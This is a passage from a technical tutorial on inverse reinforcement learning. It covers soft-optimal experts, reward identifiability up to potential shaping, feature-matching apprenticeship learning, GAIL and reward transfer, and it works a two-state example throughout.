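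Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal policies differ when mistakes matter more in some situations than in others. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a traveller who chooses between a direct train and a slightly faster route with connections to catch. Suppose the faster route is worth 0.5 more to a traveller who makes no mistakes, but at the next step only one of ten platforms is right and the other nine are ruinous, while on the direct train all ten actions are equally harmless. A Boltzmann-rational traveller with $\beta = 1$ is 1.6 times as likely to take the faster route as the direct train. A soft-optimal traveller with $\alpha = 1$ gets a discounted bonus of $0.9 \times \log 10 \approx 2.07$ for the freedom to act carelessly on the direct train, and is 4.8 times as likely to take the direct train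 as the faster route. Skalse and Abate suggest that this makes soft-optimality a plausible model of people with limited attention, who tend to avoid plans that are sensitive to mistakes.

Economists derive the same formula without a bonus for randomness. In their models, the agent receives a private random shock to the payoff of each option and then always chooses the best option. Kang proves that if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale, the choice probabilities are those of a soft-optimal agent with $\alpha = 1$. No record of states and actions could show whether Harold Zurcher chose at random between repairing and replacing his engines or knew something about each bus beyond its mileage.

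### Maximum causal entropy

The entropy bonus originally came from the different question of which policy to infer when many fit the data equally well. The derivation in Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) assumes, as Ng and Russell's second algorithm does, that the reward is a weighted sum of features $\phi(s,a)$. A policy that collects the same expected discounted amount of each feature as the expert then earns the same reward as the expert, whatever the weights are. The aim is therefore to find a policy that matches the expert's feature totals.

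Many policies usually collect the same feature totals as the expert. In the two-state example, let the features be "in A" and "in B", and let the expert take the better action 71 percent of the time. Starting from A, the expert collects about 3.6 units of "in A" and 6.4 of "in B". A policy that always leaves A and, when in B, stays there 55 percent of the time collects the same totals.

Maximum causal entropy IRL breaks the tie by selecting the policy whose choices are as random as the totals allow:

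$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[-\sum_t \gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The subscript $E$ stands for the expert. The idea is to assume nothing beyond what the data require. We can solve a constrained problem like this by giving each constraint a coefficient, called a Lagrange multiplier. Here the multipliers are the weights of a reward, and the selected policy is soft-optimal for that reward with $\alpha = 1$.

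The algorithm alternates between computing the soft-optimal policy for the current weights and adjusting those weights. It raises the weight of each feature that the expert collects more of than the policy does, and lowers the others. In the example, weights of (0, 0) give a policy that chooses each action with equal probability in both states and collects 5.5 units of A and 4.5 of B. The expert collects 1.9 more of B and 1.9 less of A, so the weight of B goes up and that of A goes down by the same amount. With small enough steps, the weights settle at (−0.5, 0.5), where the policy's totals match the expert's. The true reward is (0, 1), so the algorithm has recovered the difference in reward between the two states, but not the constant 0.5 added to both.

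Causal entropy measures only the randomness in the agent's choices, each given what the agent knows at the time. The ordinary entropy of a whole trajectory also includes randomness in the environment, and Gleave and Toyer explain that maximising it would bias the model towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. In a deterministic environment such as the two-state example, the two entropies are the same.

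### What action probabilities reveal

When actions tie for the highest value, an exactly optimal agent can mix them in any proportions, but the entropy bonus leaves only one optimal mix. In each state, a soft-optimal agent chooses its action probabilities $q$ to maximise $\sum_a q_a Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) + \alpha H(q)$. The first term is linear in $q$ and the entropy is strictly concave, so the sum has only one maximiser. The equations for the soft values also have only one solution, so each reward leads to exactly one soft-optimal policy.

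The bonus rules out the zero reward in most cases. If the reward is zero, or any other constant, the agent's choices affect only the bonus, so it chooses uniformly at random in every state. An expert that prefers some action, even slightly, can't be soft-optimal for such a reward. The Boltzmann-rational model rules out constant rewards too, because they give all actions the same value and therefore the same probability.

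Taking logarithms in the soft-optimal formula shows what the probabilities reveal:

$$\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)} = Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{soft}}(s,b)$$

For a Boltzmann-rational expert, the same holds with $1/\beta$ in place of $\alpha$ and $Q^*$ in place of $Q_{\text{soft}}$. An observer can infer how much reward a mistake loses from how often the expert makes it, and can therefore tell the rewards (0.99, 1) from (0, 1), which is impossible with an exactly optimal expert. A soft-optimal expert with $\alpha = 1$ takes the better action 73 percent of the time for (0, 1) but only 50.2 percent of the time for (0.99, 1).

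Under the soft-optimal model, an inconsistent expert no longer forces the reward to be constant. If the expert moves out of A three times out of four, the model with $\alpha = 1$ implies that moving is worth $\log 3 \approx 1.1$ more than staying. Gleave and Toyer count this among the main advantages of the approach for modelling people, because any demonstrations have some probability under the model, even if they aren't perfectly optimal for any interesting reward.

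All of this information comes from the assumption that the expert makes a mistake less often when it loses more reward. An expert that presses the wrong button one time in ten, however much reward it loses, reveals no more about its reward than a perfect one. The researcher also has to know $\alpha$ or $\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 2 and the researcher assumes 1, every inferred difference is half its true size.

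The models also can't represent an expert that never makes mistakes, like the original one in the two-state example. The logarithm of a probability of zero is minus infinity, so no finite reward makes its policy soft-optimal. An algorithm fitted to this policy will push the two states' rewards further and further apart. Even with a noisy expert, estimates for rare actions are sensitive to small changes in the data. If a recording shows an action twice in a thousand visits to a state instead of once, the action's estimated value rises by about $0.69\alpha$.

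### One reward for every value function

Knowing every difference in action value within a state still doesn't determine the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what is left over for soft-optimal experts. Take a policy $\pi$ that gives every action a positive probability, and choose any function $v$ of the state. Then exactly one reward has $\pi$ as its soft-optimal policy and $v$ as its soft value:

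$$r(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

We can check this by adding the discounted next value $\gamma\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$ to both sides, which gives the soft action value $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s)$. Substituting this into the formula for $V_{\text{soft}}$ gives $v(s)$, because the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting both values into the formula for the policy then gives $\pi$.

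The policy contains no information about $v$. Any two choices of $v$ give rewards that differ by potential shaping, so shaping accounts for all the remaining ambiguity. Kang credits this result to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar, who in 2002 proved a version of it for models with random shocks.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy provides only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so $n$ of the reward's numbers remain free. In the two-state example, the reward has four numbers and the policy fixes two. For a 16 × 16 grid with five actions, the policy fixes 1,024 of the reward's 1,280 numbers and leaves 256 free, one for each cell.

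The simplest choice is $v = 0$, which makes the reward of each action $\alpha$ times the logarithm of its probability under the expert's policy. This is another reward for imitation, and it fits any expert that gives every action nonzero probability. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods in effect treat the expert's value function as constant, and so assume the expert is myopic.

Economists usually choose a different member of the set. They set the reward of one "anchor" action, such as replacing the engine in the bus study, to zero in every state, and the policy then determines the rest of the reward. Kang describes this as a normalisation, not a restriction, because shaping can make any reward meet the condition. But the inferred rewards can be misleading if the anchor action's true reward isn't zero. With "stay" as the anchor in the two-state example, the inferred reward is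 9 for moving from A to B and −9 for moving back. Taken literally, this means the expert values moving to B but not being there.

The four rewards below all lead to the same soft-optimal policy with $\alpha = 1$, in which the expert takes the better action 71 percent of the time.

| Action | True reward | Shaped by the optimal value | Log-probability ($v = 0$) | "Stay" anchored at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
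| Move in A | 0 | 0 | −0.34 | 9 |
| Stay in A | 0 | −0.9 | −1.24 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0 | −0.34 | 0 |
| Move in B | 1 | −0.9 | −1.24 | −9 |

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from this result that a single environment identifies the reward only partially. It uses least squares to pick one reward from the set of compatible rewards, and bounds the error of estimating it from a finite sample. Narrowing this set requires different data. For instance, Cao and colleagues show that data from two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant.

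### What each model identifies

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) extended the analysis to all three models and to rewards $r(s,a,s')$ that also depend on the next state. For state-action rewards, they found that a Boltzmann-rational policy with known $\beta$ and a soft-optimal policy with known $\alpha$ each determine the reward up to potential shaping. The two models can still predict different behaviour for the same reward, as they did for the traveller.

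An exactly optimal policy is consistent with many more rewards. One can construct them by choosing any value for each state, giving the optimal actions exactly the rewards that produce those values, and giving every other action any lower reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that this method yields all the rewards with the same optimal actions and no others. If both states in the example have a value of 0, the expert's two actions must have a reward of 0, while the other two can have any negative rewards, such as −0.9 and −0.9, or −0.1 and −10. The policy determines which action is best in each state, but none of the four rewards. A flawless expert is less informative than an erratic one because only the erratic one shows how it ranks the actions it should avoid.

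Even this result assumes that the expert takes every optimal action some of the time. If it breaks ties by always choosing the same action, an observer can't tell whether the actions it never takes are worse or equally good. A constant reward such as (5, 5) therefore fits the expert that always moves in A and stays in B.

Rewards that depend on the next state add another ambiguity. Suppose that "move" in A now works only half the time. A reward of 0 for trying has the same average as a reward of 10 when the move succeeds and −10 when it fails. Action values depend only on the average, so an expert of any of the three kinds behaves identically under both rewards. Skalse and colleagues call such changes S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state. They include arbitrary changes to the reward for transitions that can't happen. In the original example, where "stay" always works, the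 reward for pressing "stay" in A and landing in B could be a million without affecting the expert's behaviour. If the reward depends only on the state and action, this ambiguity disappears and only shaping remains.

So far the researcher has known the policy in every state. Recorded trajectories reveal almost as much if the expert is noisy, because it tries every action and eventually reaches every state it can. The only information lost is about the rewards of unreachable transitions. An exactly optimal expert may avoid whole regions, and the rewards there can take almost any value, as long as entering the region doesn't become worthwhile. If the expert starts in B and always stays there, the reward for staying in A could be 1,000 per step, provided that the reward for moving from B to A is −10,000.

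These theorems cover finite sets of states and actions, but a robot arm's joint angles and speeds vary continuously. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result for soft-optimal experts to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Observed trajectories again determine the reward up to potential shaping and changes that have zero probability of affecting the reward received. For example, the reward could differ at a single exact joint angle if the arm has zero probability of stopping there.

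Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also treat rewards that are weighted sums of features. The weights can change in some directions without affecting the expert's trajectories, and these directions are the same whatever the true weights are. The function that the IRL algorithm minimises has no curvature in these directions. With the features "in A" and "in B", the only such direction is to add the same amount to both weights, so the maximum causal entropy algorithm recovered the difference between the two states' rewards but not the constant.

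### Ambiguity relative to a use

As with the selection rules, how much this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate formalise this by grouping rewards in two ways, by the behaviour they produce and by the outcome they lead to in an application. The data are sufficient if rewards that produce the same behaviour always lead to the same outcome, because there is then no need to tell them apart.

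If the goal is only to compute an optimal policy for the environment in which the expert acted, data from either noisy model are sufficient. Data from an exactly optimal expert are also sufficient if the expert shows all of its optimal actions, because the learned reward then has the same optimal actions as the true one. For this purpose, a researcher can ignore the difference between a reward for being in B and a penalty for deviating from the expert.

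A reinforcement learning algorithm may not find the optimal policy, however, and then it matters how the learned reward ranks the other policies. The noisy models preserve the whole ranking, because shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount. Assuming that the expert is exactly optimal almost never guarantees this. For example, the expert's policy is the only optimal policy under a reward that gives 0 for the expert's actions, −0.1 for staying in A and −10 for moving in B. But from A, "stay everywhere" is worth −1 and "move everywhere" about −47 under this reward, whereas under the true reward they are worth 0 and 4.74. An algorithm choosing between these two policies would therefore pick the wrong one. Data from a Boltzmann-rational expert with $\beta = 1$ would have excluded this reward, since such an expert would move out of A only 52 percent of the time under it, compared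 with 71 percent under the true reward.

Skalse and Abate attach two conditions to their reassuring result for the noisy models: the expert must behave as the model assumes, and the learned reward must be used only in the environment where it was learned. Even when both conditions hold, we can't determine what the expert values, because the reward for being in B and the penalty for deviating from the expert rank all policies identically but describe different goals.

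## A second goal: performing as well as the expert

Most people who want a machine to copy an expert have no use for the reward itself. They want a policy that does the job, and a reward is one way to get it. Apprenticeship learning therefore sets a goal for the policy alone:

$$V_{r^*}^{\pi}(s_0) \;\ge\; V_{r^*}^{\pi_E}(s_0) - \epsilon$$

Here $r^*$ is the expert's true reward, which the learner never sees, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) calls the difference between the two values the imitation gap. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) observed that researchers often judge IRL algorithms by the policies that the learned rewards produce, and asked why an algorithm judged this way should learn a reward at all.

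### Actions, occupancy and value

A learner can try to match the expert's action probabilities in every state, its occupancy measure, or its value under the unknown reward. Matching the action probabilities also matches the occupancy measure, because the policy and the dynamics together determine where the agent goes. Matching the occupancy measure also matches the value under every reward.

According to Ho and Ermon, *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) proved that only one policy produces a given occupancy measure, though this holds only for the states the policy visits. Matching occupancy exactly is therefore nearly the same as matching actions exactly.

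Matching the expert's value is a much weaker requirement. Suppose we add a third state, C, to the two-state example. C also gives a reward of 1 per step, and a third button leads from A to C. A learner that goes to C and stays there achieves a value of 9, as the expert does, although it presses a different button at the first step and never visits B.

A learner without the reward can't tell that C is as good as B. It has to aim for something stronger that guarantees it performs as well as the expert, and how much stronger depends on what the researcher knows about the reward. If B and C are both charging stations, and charging is all the expert could care about, the learner only needs to match the time the expert spends charging. If the researcher knows nothing about the reward, the learner has to match the expert's whole occupancy measure.

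### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r^*(s) = w^*\cdot\phi(s)$. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The feature counts of a policy are the discounted totals it expects to collect:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\right]$$

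With the features "in A" and "in B", the expert's counts are 1 for A and 9 for B. Equal counts give equal value for every linear reward, and the proof takes two lines:

$$V_w^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\, w\cdot\phi(s_t)\right] = w\cdot\mu(\pi)$$

$$\mu(\pi)=\mu(\pi_E)\;\Longrightarrow\; w\cdot\mu(\pi) = w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)\quad\text{for every } w$$

If the two count vectors match only approximately, the values are still close. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality guarantees that the values differ by at most $\epsilon$ if the distance between the vectors is at most $\epsilon$ and $w$ has length at most 1.

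The proof doesn't require the expert to be optimal. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to maximise its reward, perhaps without success. Under the traditional goal, by contrast, the reward had to be constant if the expert sometimes left A and sometimes stayed there.

To find a policy with the right counts, their algorithm alternates between rewards and policies:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature counts.
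2. Find the weights $w$, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin $t$.
3. If $t \le \epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise solve the forward problem for the reward $w\cdot\phi$, add the new policy and its counts to the list, and return to step 2.

Step 2 resembles Ng and Russell's third algorithm, but the limit on the length of $w$ means it can be read geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its feature counts, and mixtures of policies fill in the space between the points. The margin $t$ is the distance from the expert's point to the nearest mixture, and $w$ gives the direction from that mixture to the expert. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler "projection" version, which keeps a single running mixture and adds the newest policy to it in the proportion that brings it closest to the expert.

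When the loop stops, at least one policy on the list is at most $\epsilon$ worse than the expert, whatever the true weights are, but the algorithm doesn't identify which one. A designer can test the policies and pick one. Alternatively, the learner can choose a policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average counts close to the expert's.

The noisy expert takes the better action 71 percent of the time and has counts (3.6, 6.4). If the algorithm starts from "stay everywhere", with counts (10, 0), the best weights are (−0.71, 0.71) and the margin is about 9. The optimal policy for that reward goes to B and stays, with counts (1, 9). The expert's point lies on the line between these two, so no weights give the expert a higher value than both policies, and the loop stops. A mixture that stays in A forever in 29 percent of runs, and goes to B and stays there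 in the other 71 percent, has exactly the expert's counts and therefore its value, 6.4. But the expert moves back and forth between the two states, and no single run of the mixture does. A designer who inspected the list of policies might well choose the second one and get 9.

Abbeel and Ng stress that their algorithm need not recover the true reward, and that the guarantee depends only on matching the counts. In the noisy expert's case, the best margin at the last visit to step 2 is zero, and only equal weights for A and B achieve it, so the reward is constant. A constant reward, which was the standard failure under the traditional goal, here means that the algorithm has finished. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents the method as a way around the ambiguity of the reward.

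### What the guarantee costs, and how it held up in experiments

With $k$ features, the loop ends after a number of rounds of the order of

$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}$$

The learner has only recordings of the expert, so it must also estimate the expert's counts. To succeed with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

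recorded trajectories. For the two-state example, with a tolerance of 1 and a 5 percent chance of failure, that comes to about 1,750 trajectories. The figure is a worst case, since one trajectory from A shows everything about the perfect expert. What matters more is that the number of states doesn't appear in either formula. If the features can't express the true reward exactly, the extra loss is proportional to the largest error in any state.

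Abbeel and Ng's first experiment shows why this helps. They used a 128 × 128 grid divided into 64 square regions, with one feature per region and a reward in only a few of them. Each move had a 30 percent chance of going in a random direction. The learner needed a few trajectories to come close to the expert's performance, far fewer than three methods that copied the expert's actions. It needed even fewer when the researchers told it which regions had rewards, but not how large the rewards were.

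In the second experiment, one of the researchers drove a simulated car on a highway for two minutes in each of five styles. These included avoiding collisions, hitting as many cars as possible, and staying in the middle lane while ignoring other cars. The features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds, the researchers picked a policy for each style by inspection, and in every case it reproduced the style. When avoiding collisions, for example, both the driver and the learned policy spent 60 percent of the time in the right lane. Nobody had written down a true reward, so the researchers couldn't measure the loss of value. They could only compare the feature counts and watch how the policy drove.

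The learned weights also made sense, although the theory doesn't guarantee this. Two of the drivers had the same collision count, 0.06, but the weight on collisions was 0.108 for the one who left the hard shoulder to hit cars on purpose and 0.009 for the one who drove along the middle lane without caring about collisions.

### Playing against the worst possible reward

Matching has an obvious drawback when the expert is bad. The guarantee is two-sided, so the apprentice performs almost as well as the expert and, as Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, put it, "also almost as badly". They replaced matching with a game. The apprentice chooses a policy, possibly a mixture, and an opponent chooses the reward weights that make the apprentice look worst next to the expert:

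$$v^* = \max_{\pi}\;\min_{w}\;\big[\,w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)\,\big]$$

The weights must add up to 1 and can't be negative, which means the researcher has to define each feature so that more of it is better, other things being equal.

The value of the game, $v^*$, is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value is the same if the opponent commits to a reward first. The apprentice can then choose an optimal policy for that reward, which is at least as good as the expert's. Because the opponent can put all the weight on any one feature, an apprentice that achieves $v^* \ge 0$ must collect at least as much of every feature as the expert does. When $v^*$ is positive, the apprentice collects more of every feature and beats the expert by at least $v^*$ under any allowed reward. This can happen only if the expert is suboptimal, since nobody can beat an optimal expert under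 its own reward.

In the two-state example, suppose the researcher knows that A is bad and B is good, but not how bad or how good. The features are then "in A" with a minus sign and "in B" with a plus sign. The noisy expert's counts become (−3.6, 6.4), while going to B and staying there gives (−1, 9), which is 2.6 better on both. The apprentice does not copy the expert's mistakes and earns 9 instead of 6.4. Because all the useful information here is in the signs, it would do the same after watching an expert that never left A, or with no expert at all.

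If the features are "in A" and "in B", both assumed to be good, the advantage disappears. The two counts always add up to 10, so the apprentice can spend more time in B only by spending less in A, and the best it can do is match the expert. Syed and Schapire recommend including both a feature and its negative when the sign is uncertain. That makes $v^*$ zero, so the method goes back to imitating the expert.

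Their algorithm keeps a weight on each feature, finds the best policy for the current weights, and then lowers the weights, most sharply for the features on which that policy does best relative to the expert. After enough rounds, it returns an equal mixture of all the policies it found. The number of rounds grows with $\log k$ instead of $k \log k$. Syed, Bowling and Schapire later recast the problem as a linear program, which ran up to 100 times faster and produced a single policy instead of a mixture.

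Syed and Schapire tested the game in a driving simulator whose features rewarded speed and penalised collisions and leaving the road. A fast, careless expert had 1.1 collisions per second. The projection algorithm reproduced that rate, while the game-playing apprentice drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. It couldn't slow down to avoid the remaining collisions, because it would then have done worse than the expert under a reward for speed alone. A second expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions per second. The projection algorithm copied this behaviour too, while the game-playing apprentice drove at medium speed with no collisions.

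Whether that last result is an improvement depends on what the driver wanted. Abbeel and Ng treated hitting cars as a legitimate driving style for their learner to match, but Syed and Schapire fix the signs of the reward weights in advance, which rules out a preference for collisions. The apprentice can correct the expert if those signs are right, but if they are wrong, it can do worse than the expert and the guarantee does not apply.

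### Why IRL followed by reinforcement learning is occupancy matching

The choice of features limits how well feature matching can imitate an expert. Ho and Ermon wanted a method that could imitate any expert, so they allowed every possible reward on states and actions. They asked what policy results from running maximum causal entropy IRL and then training an agent on the recovered reward, and found that it has exactly the expert's occupancy measure.

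The reason is the same one that made reward weights appear as Lagrange multipliers in feature matching. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the expert's feature counts are its occupancy measure, up to scaling, so matching the counts means matching the occupancy measures. The reward consists of the multipliers for these matching constraints. IRL finds the multipliers, and reinforcement learning then uses them to find the policy that satisfies the constraints. An algorithm that can match the occupancy measures directly doesn't need to find the reward first.

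With a limited number of recordings, though, an exact match is a bad idea. In a large environment the recordings contain only a tiny fraction of all states and actions, and a learner that matched them exactly would have to avoid everything else. Ho and Ermon therefore add a penalty $\psi(r)$ on rewards. With $H(\pi)$ for the policy's total discounted entropy, they show that the two-stage procedure solves

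$$\min_\pi\;\Big\{\max_r\big[\,V_r^{\pi_E}(s_0) - V_r^{\pi}(s_0) - \psi(r)\,\big] - H(\pi)\Big\}$$

The inner maximum is the largest difference in value between the two policies that any reward can produce, after subtracting the penalty. It measures how far apart the policies are, and each choice of penalty gives a different measure. Without a penalty, the apprentice must match the expert exactly. A penalty that allows only linear rewards with weights of length at most 1 gives Abbeel and Ng's distance between feature counts. One that allows only Syed and Schapire's weights gives the apprentice's largest shortfall on any single feature.

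Apart from the entropy and the penalty, this is the game behind the traditional goal, with the order of the players reversed. Instead of looking for a reward under which the expert does at least as well as every other policy, apprenticeship learning looks for a policy that does about as well as the expert under every reward. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues show that a wide range of imitation methods solve some version of this game. They also show that if the true reward is among those the opponent may choose, an average error of $\epsilon$ per step leads to a loss that grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

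### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon's own choice of penalty turns the inner problem into a classification task. The resulting method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), takes its name from generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator learns to fool a classifier that tries to tell its images from real ones. In GAIL, the policy plays the generator's part. A neural network called the discriminator looks at a state-action pair and outputs $D(s,a)$, the estimated probability that the pair came from the learner and not from the expert. The full problem is

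$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\sum_{s,a}\Big\{d^\pi(s,a)\,\log D(s,a) + d^{\pi_E}(s,a)\,\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big\} - \lambda H(\pi)$$

where $d^\pi$ and $d^{\pi_E}$ are the occupancy measures of the learner and the expert, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the entropy bonus. Training repeats three steps. The current policy acts in the environment for a while, the discriminator takes a step towards separating its state-action pairs from the expert's, and the policy takes a small step towards a higher reward of $-\log D(s,a)$. This reward is high for pairs that look like the expert's.

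With unlimited data, the discriminator's best output is the learner's share of discounted time divided by the sum of the learner's and expert's shares, $d^\pi/(d^\pi + d^{\pi_E})$. Suppose the learner in the two-state example starts by pressing buttons at random, and the expert is the perfect one.

| Action | Learner's share | Expert's share | $D$ | Reward, $-\log D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move in A | 0.275 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
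| Stay in A | 0.275 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 0.225 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| Move in B | 0.225 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The learner already moves out of A more often than the expert does, only because it is in A so much, but leaving A still earns more than staying there. Staying in B earns the most. As the learner improves its policy under this reward, it shifts towards the expert's behaviour, which changes the shares and therefore the rewards. With an ideal discriminator and no entropy bonus, the policy minimises, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are equal.

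Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid figure run. In the harder tasks it almost always reached at least 70 percent of the expert's performance, and on the humanoid it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried. They also tested versions of Abbeel and Ng's and Syed and Schapire's methods, using the same policy network and the same amount of practice. Those did well on the classic small tasks but did worse than random actions on a four-legged robot called Ant. A learner can match the expert's feature counts and still perform badly if the features don't capture what makes the expert good. The entropy bonus, which comes from the theory, mattered little in practice, and Ho and Ermon set it to zero in every task but one.

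GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of practice, about as much as it took to train the experts on the true reward. Theorists have since worked on reducing both. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that with linear rewards and an entropy bonus, the excess divergence between the learner's and the expert's trajectories shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$ in earlier guarantees for IRL. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, obtain a similar fast rate in both demonstrations and practice runs for more general rewards, using an objective that penalises both the reward and the policy. To halve the plain imitation gap, the adversarial methods they compare need about four times as many demonstrations and practice runs when the expert randomises and the models are equally general.

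### Replacing the search in the inner loop

The practice takes a lot of interaction with the environment because the learner has to explore, and in many of these algorithms it has to solve a new reinforcement learning problem in every round. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy and colleagues call this backwards, since it reduces the easier problem of imitating an expert to repeatedly solving the harder problem of reinforcement learning.

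Their remedy is to start the learner's practice runs in states that the expert visited. For example, a lock might open only after twenty correct choices in a row between two buttons. Someone who presses at random from the beginning needs about a million attempts on average. Someone who can start from the expert's position just before the last press needs at most two attempts to find the right button, then at most two more from the position before that, and so on, for at most 40 in total.

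One of their algorithms works this way, moving backwards through time and learning a separate policy for each step. Another trains a single policy by starting each practice run at a random point in an expert's trajectory. Both keep the game between policy and reward but replace full reinforcement learning with an easier search. The number of interactions needed in each round then grows with the cube of the task's length instead of exponentially. The search may miss the best policy for the current reward, but apprenticeship learning only requires the learner to end up about as good as the expert overall, and doing about as well as the expert in every round is enough for that.

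However, a learner that practises only from the expert's states may not know what to do after its own mistakes, so an average error of $\epsilon$ per step can lead to a loss of up to $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps, compared with $\epsilon T$ for ordinary IRL. With an error of 0.0001 over 1,000 steps, these limits are 100 and 0.1. Swamy and colleagues therefore also tried a mixture that starts some runs from expert states and others from the normal starting point. In four out of five simulated tasks, the mixture found good policies with much less practice than an improved version of GAIL. Starting half of the runs from expert states worked best for walking robots, while starting all of them there worked best in mazes, where exploration is hardest. These methods require a way to put the learner into an arbitrary state, which is easy in most simulators but often impossible with a physical robot.

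### The reward that is left at the end

GAIL produces a policy and a discriminator, but in theory the discriminator is useless as the expert's reward. When the learner matches the expert, the discriminator can do no better than chance, so its output is 0.5, as *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) also notes. With the noisy expert, which uses every action, all four actions in the two-state example would then have a reward of $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$, and every policy would be optimal. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the discriminator unsuitable as a reward for this reason, and give theirs a special form so that they can extract a reward for use elsewhere. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) doesn't fully count GAIL as IRL, because GAIL doesn't recover the reward function.

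Real training stops short of a perfect match, so the final discriminator might still be useful as a reward. Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) tested this in *EvIL* by training new agents from scratch on the final rewards of a GAIL-style method, in the same simulated environments and with 100 expert trajectories. On Ant, the new agent's score under the true reward was negative. On three other walking robots, the new agents stopped improving well below the expert's level.

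Sapora and colleagues attribute the failure to the small policy steps that keep GAIL's computation manageable. Older algorithms solve the forward problem completely for each reward, so they test whether each one can produce a good policy from scratch. GAIL's reward only has to guide the current policy through its next step. In the two-state example, a beginner would learn from the first round's rewards to go to B and stay there, but not from the last round's, because by then the policy being trained no longer makes a beginner's mistakes.

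One of their fixes is to compare the expert with all of the learner's past policies as well as the latest one. In the example, if half the comparison data came from the random policy and half from a learner that matches the expert, staying in B would still earn 0.96, moving out of A would earn 0.43, and the two wrong actions would earn nothing. They also average several discriminators and occasionally restart the policy from scratch during training. With these changes, new agents performed much better under the final reward, although they needed a lot of training on Ant and one of the other robots.

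## A third goal: a reward that works in new environments

Recordings of one car in one city would be more useful if the reward learned from them could also be used to train a different car in a different city. Neither of the previous two goals guarantees this. Apprenticeship learning produces a policy for the environment where the expert acted, and the traditional goal only requires the expert's policy to be optimal for the learned reward in that environment.

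Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define what it means for a reward to transfer. Let $\hat r$ be the learned reward, $r^*$ the true one, and $\hat\pi_P$ the optimal policy for $\hat r$ in an environment with dynamics $P$. The learned reward is ε-transferable to a set of dynamics $\mathcal P$ if

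$$V^{*}_{r^*,P}(s_0) - V^{\hat\pi_P}_{r^*,P}(s_0) \;\le\; \epsilon \quad\text{for every } P \in \mathcal P$$

An agent that plans with the learned reward in any of these environments then achieves a true value within ε of the best possible. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour include the entropy bonus in both values, so that each reward has only one optimal policy.

To test the traditional goal, a researcher evaluates the expert's policy in the old environment under the learned reward. Testing transfer means evaluating the learner's policy in a new environment under the true reward. Outside simulations the true reward is unavailable, so the researcher has to rely on theorems about when transfer will work.

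### Swapping the buttons

Suppose we swap the effects of the two buttons in the two-state example, so that "move" keeps the agent where it is and "stay" switches it to the other state. The reward is still 0 in A and 1 in B, so the best policy from A is to press "stay" once and then "move" forever, which is worth 9.

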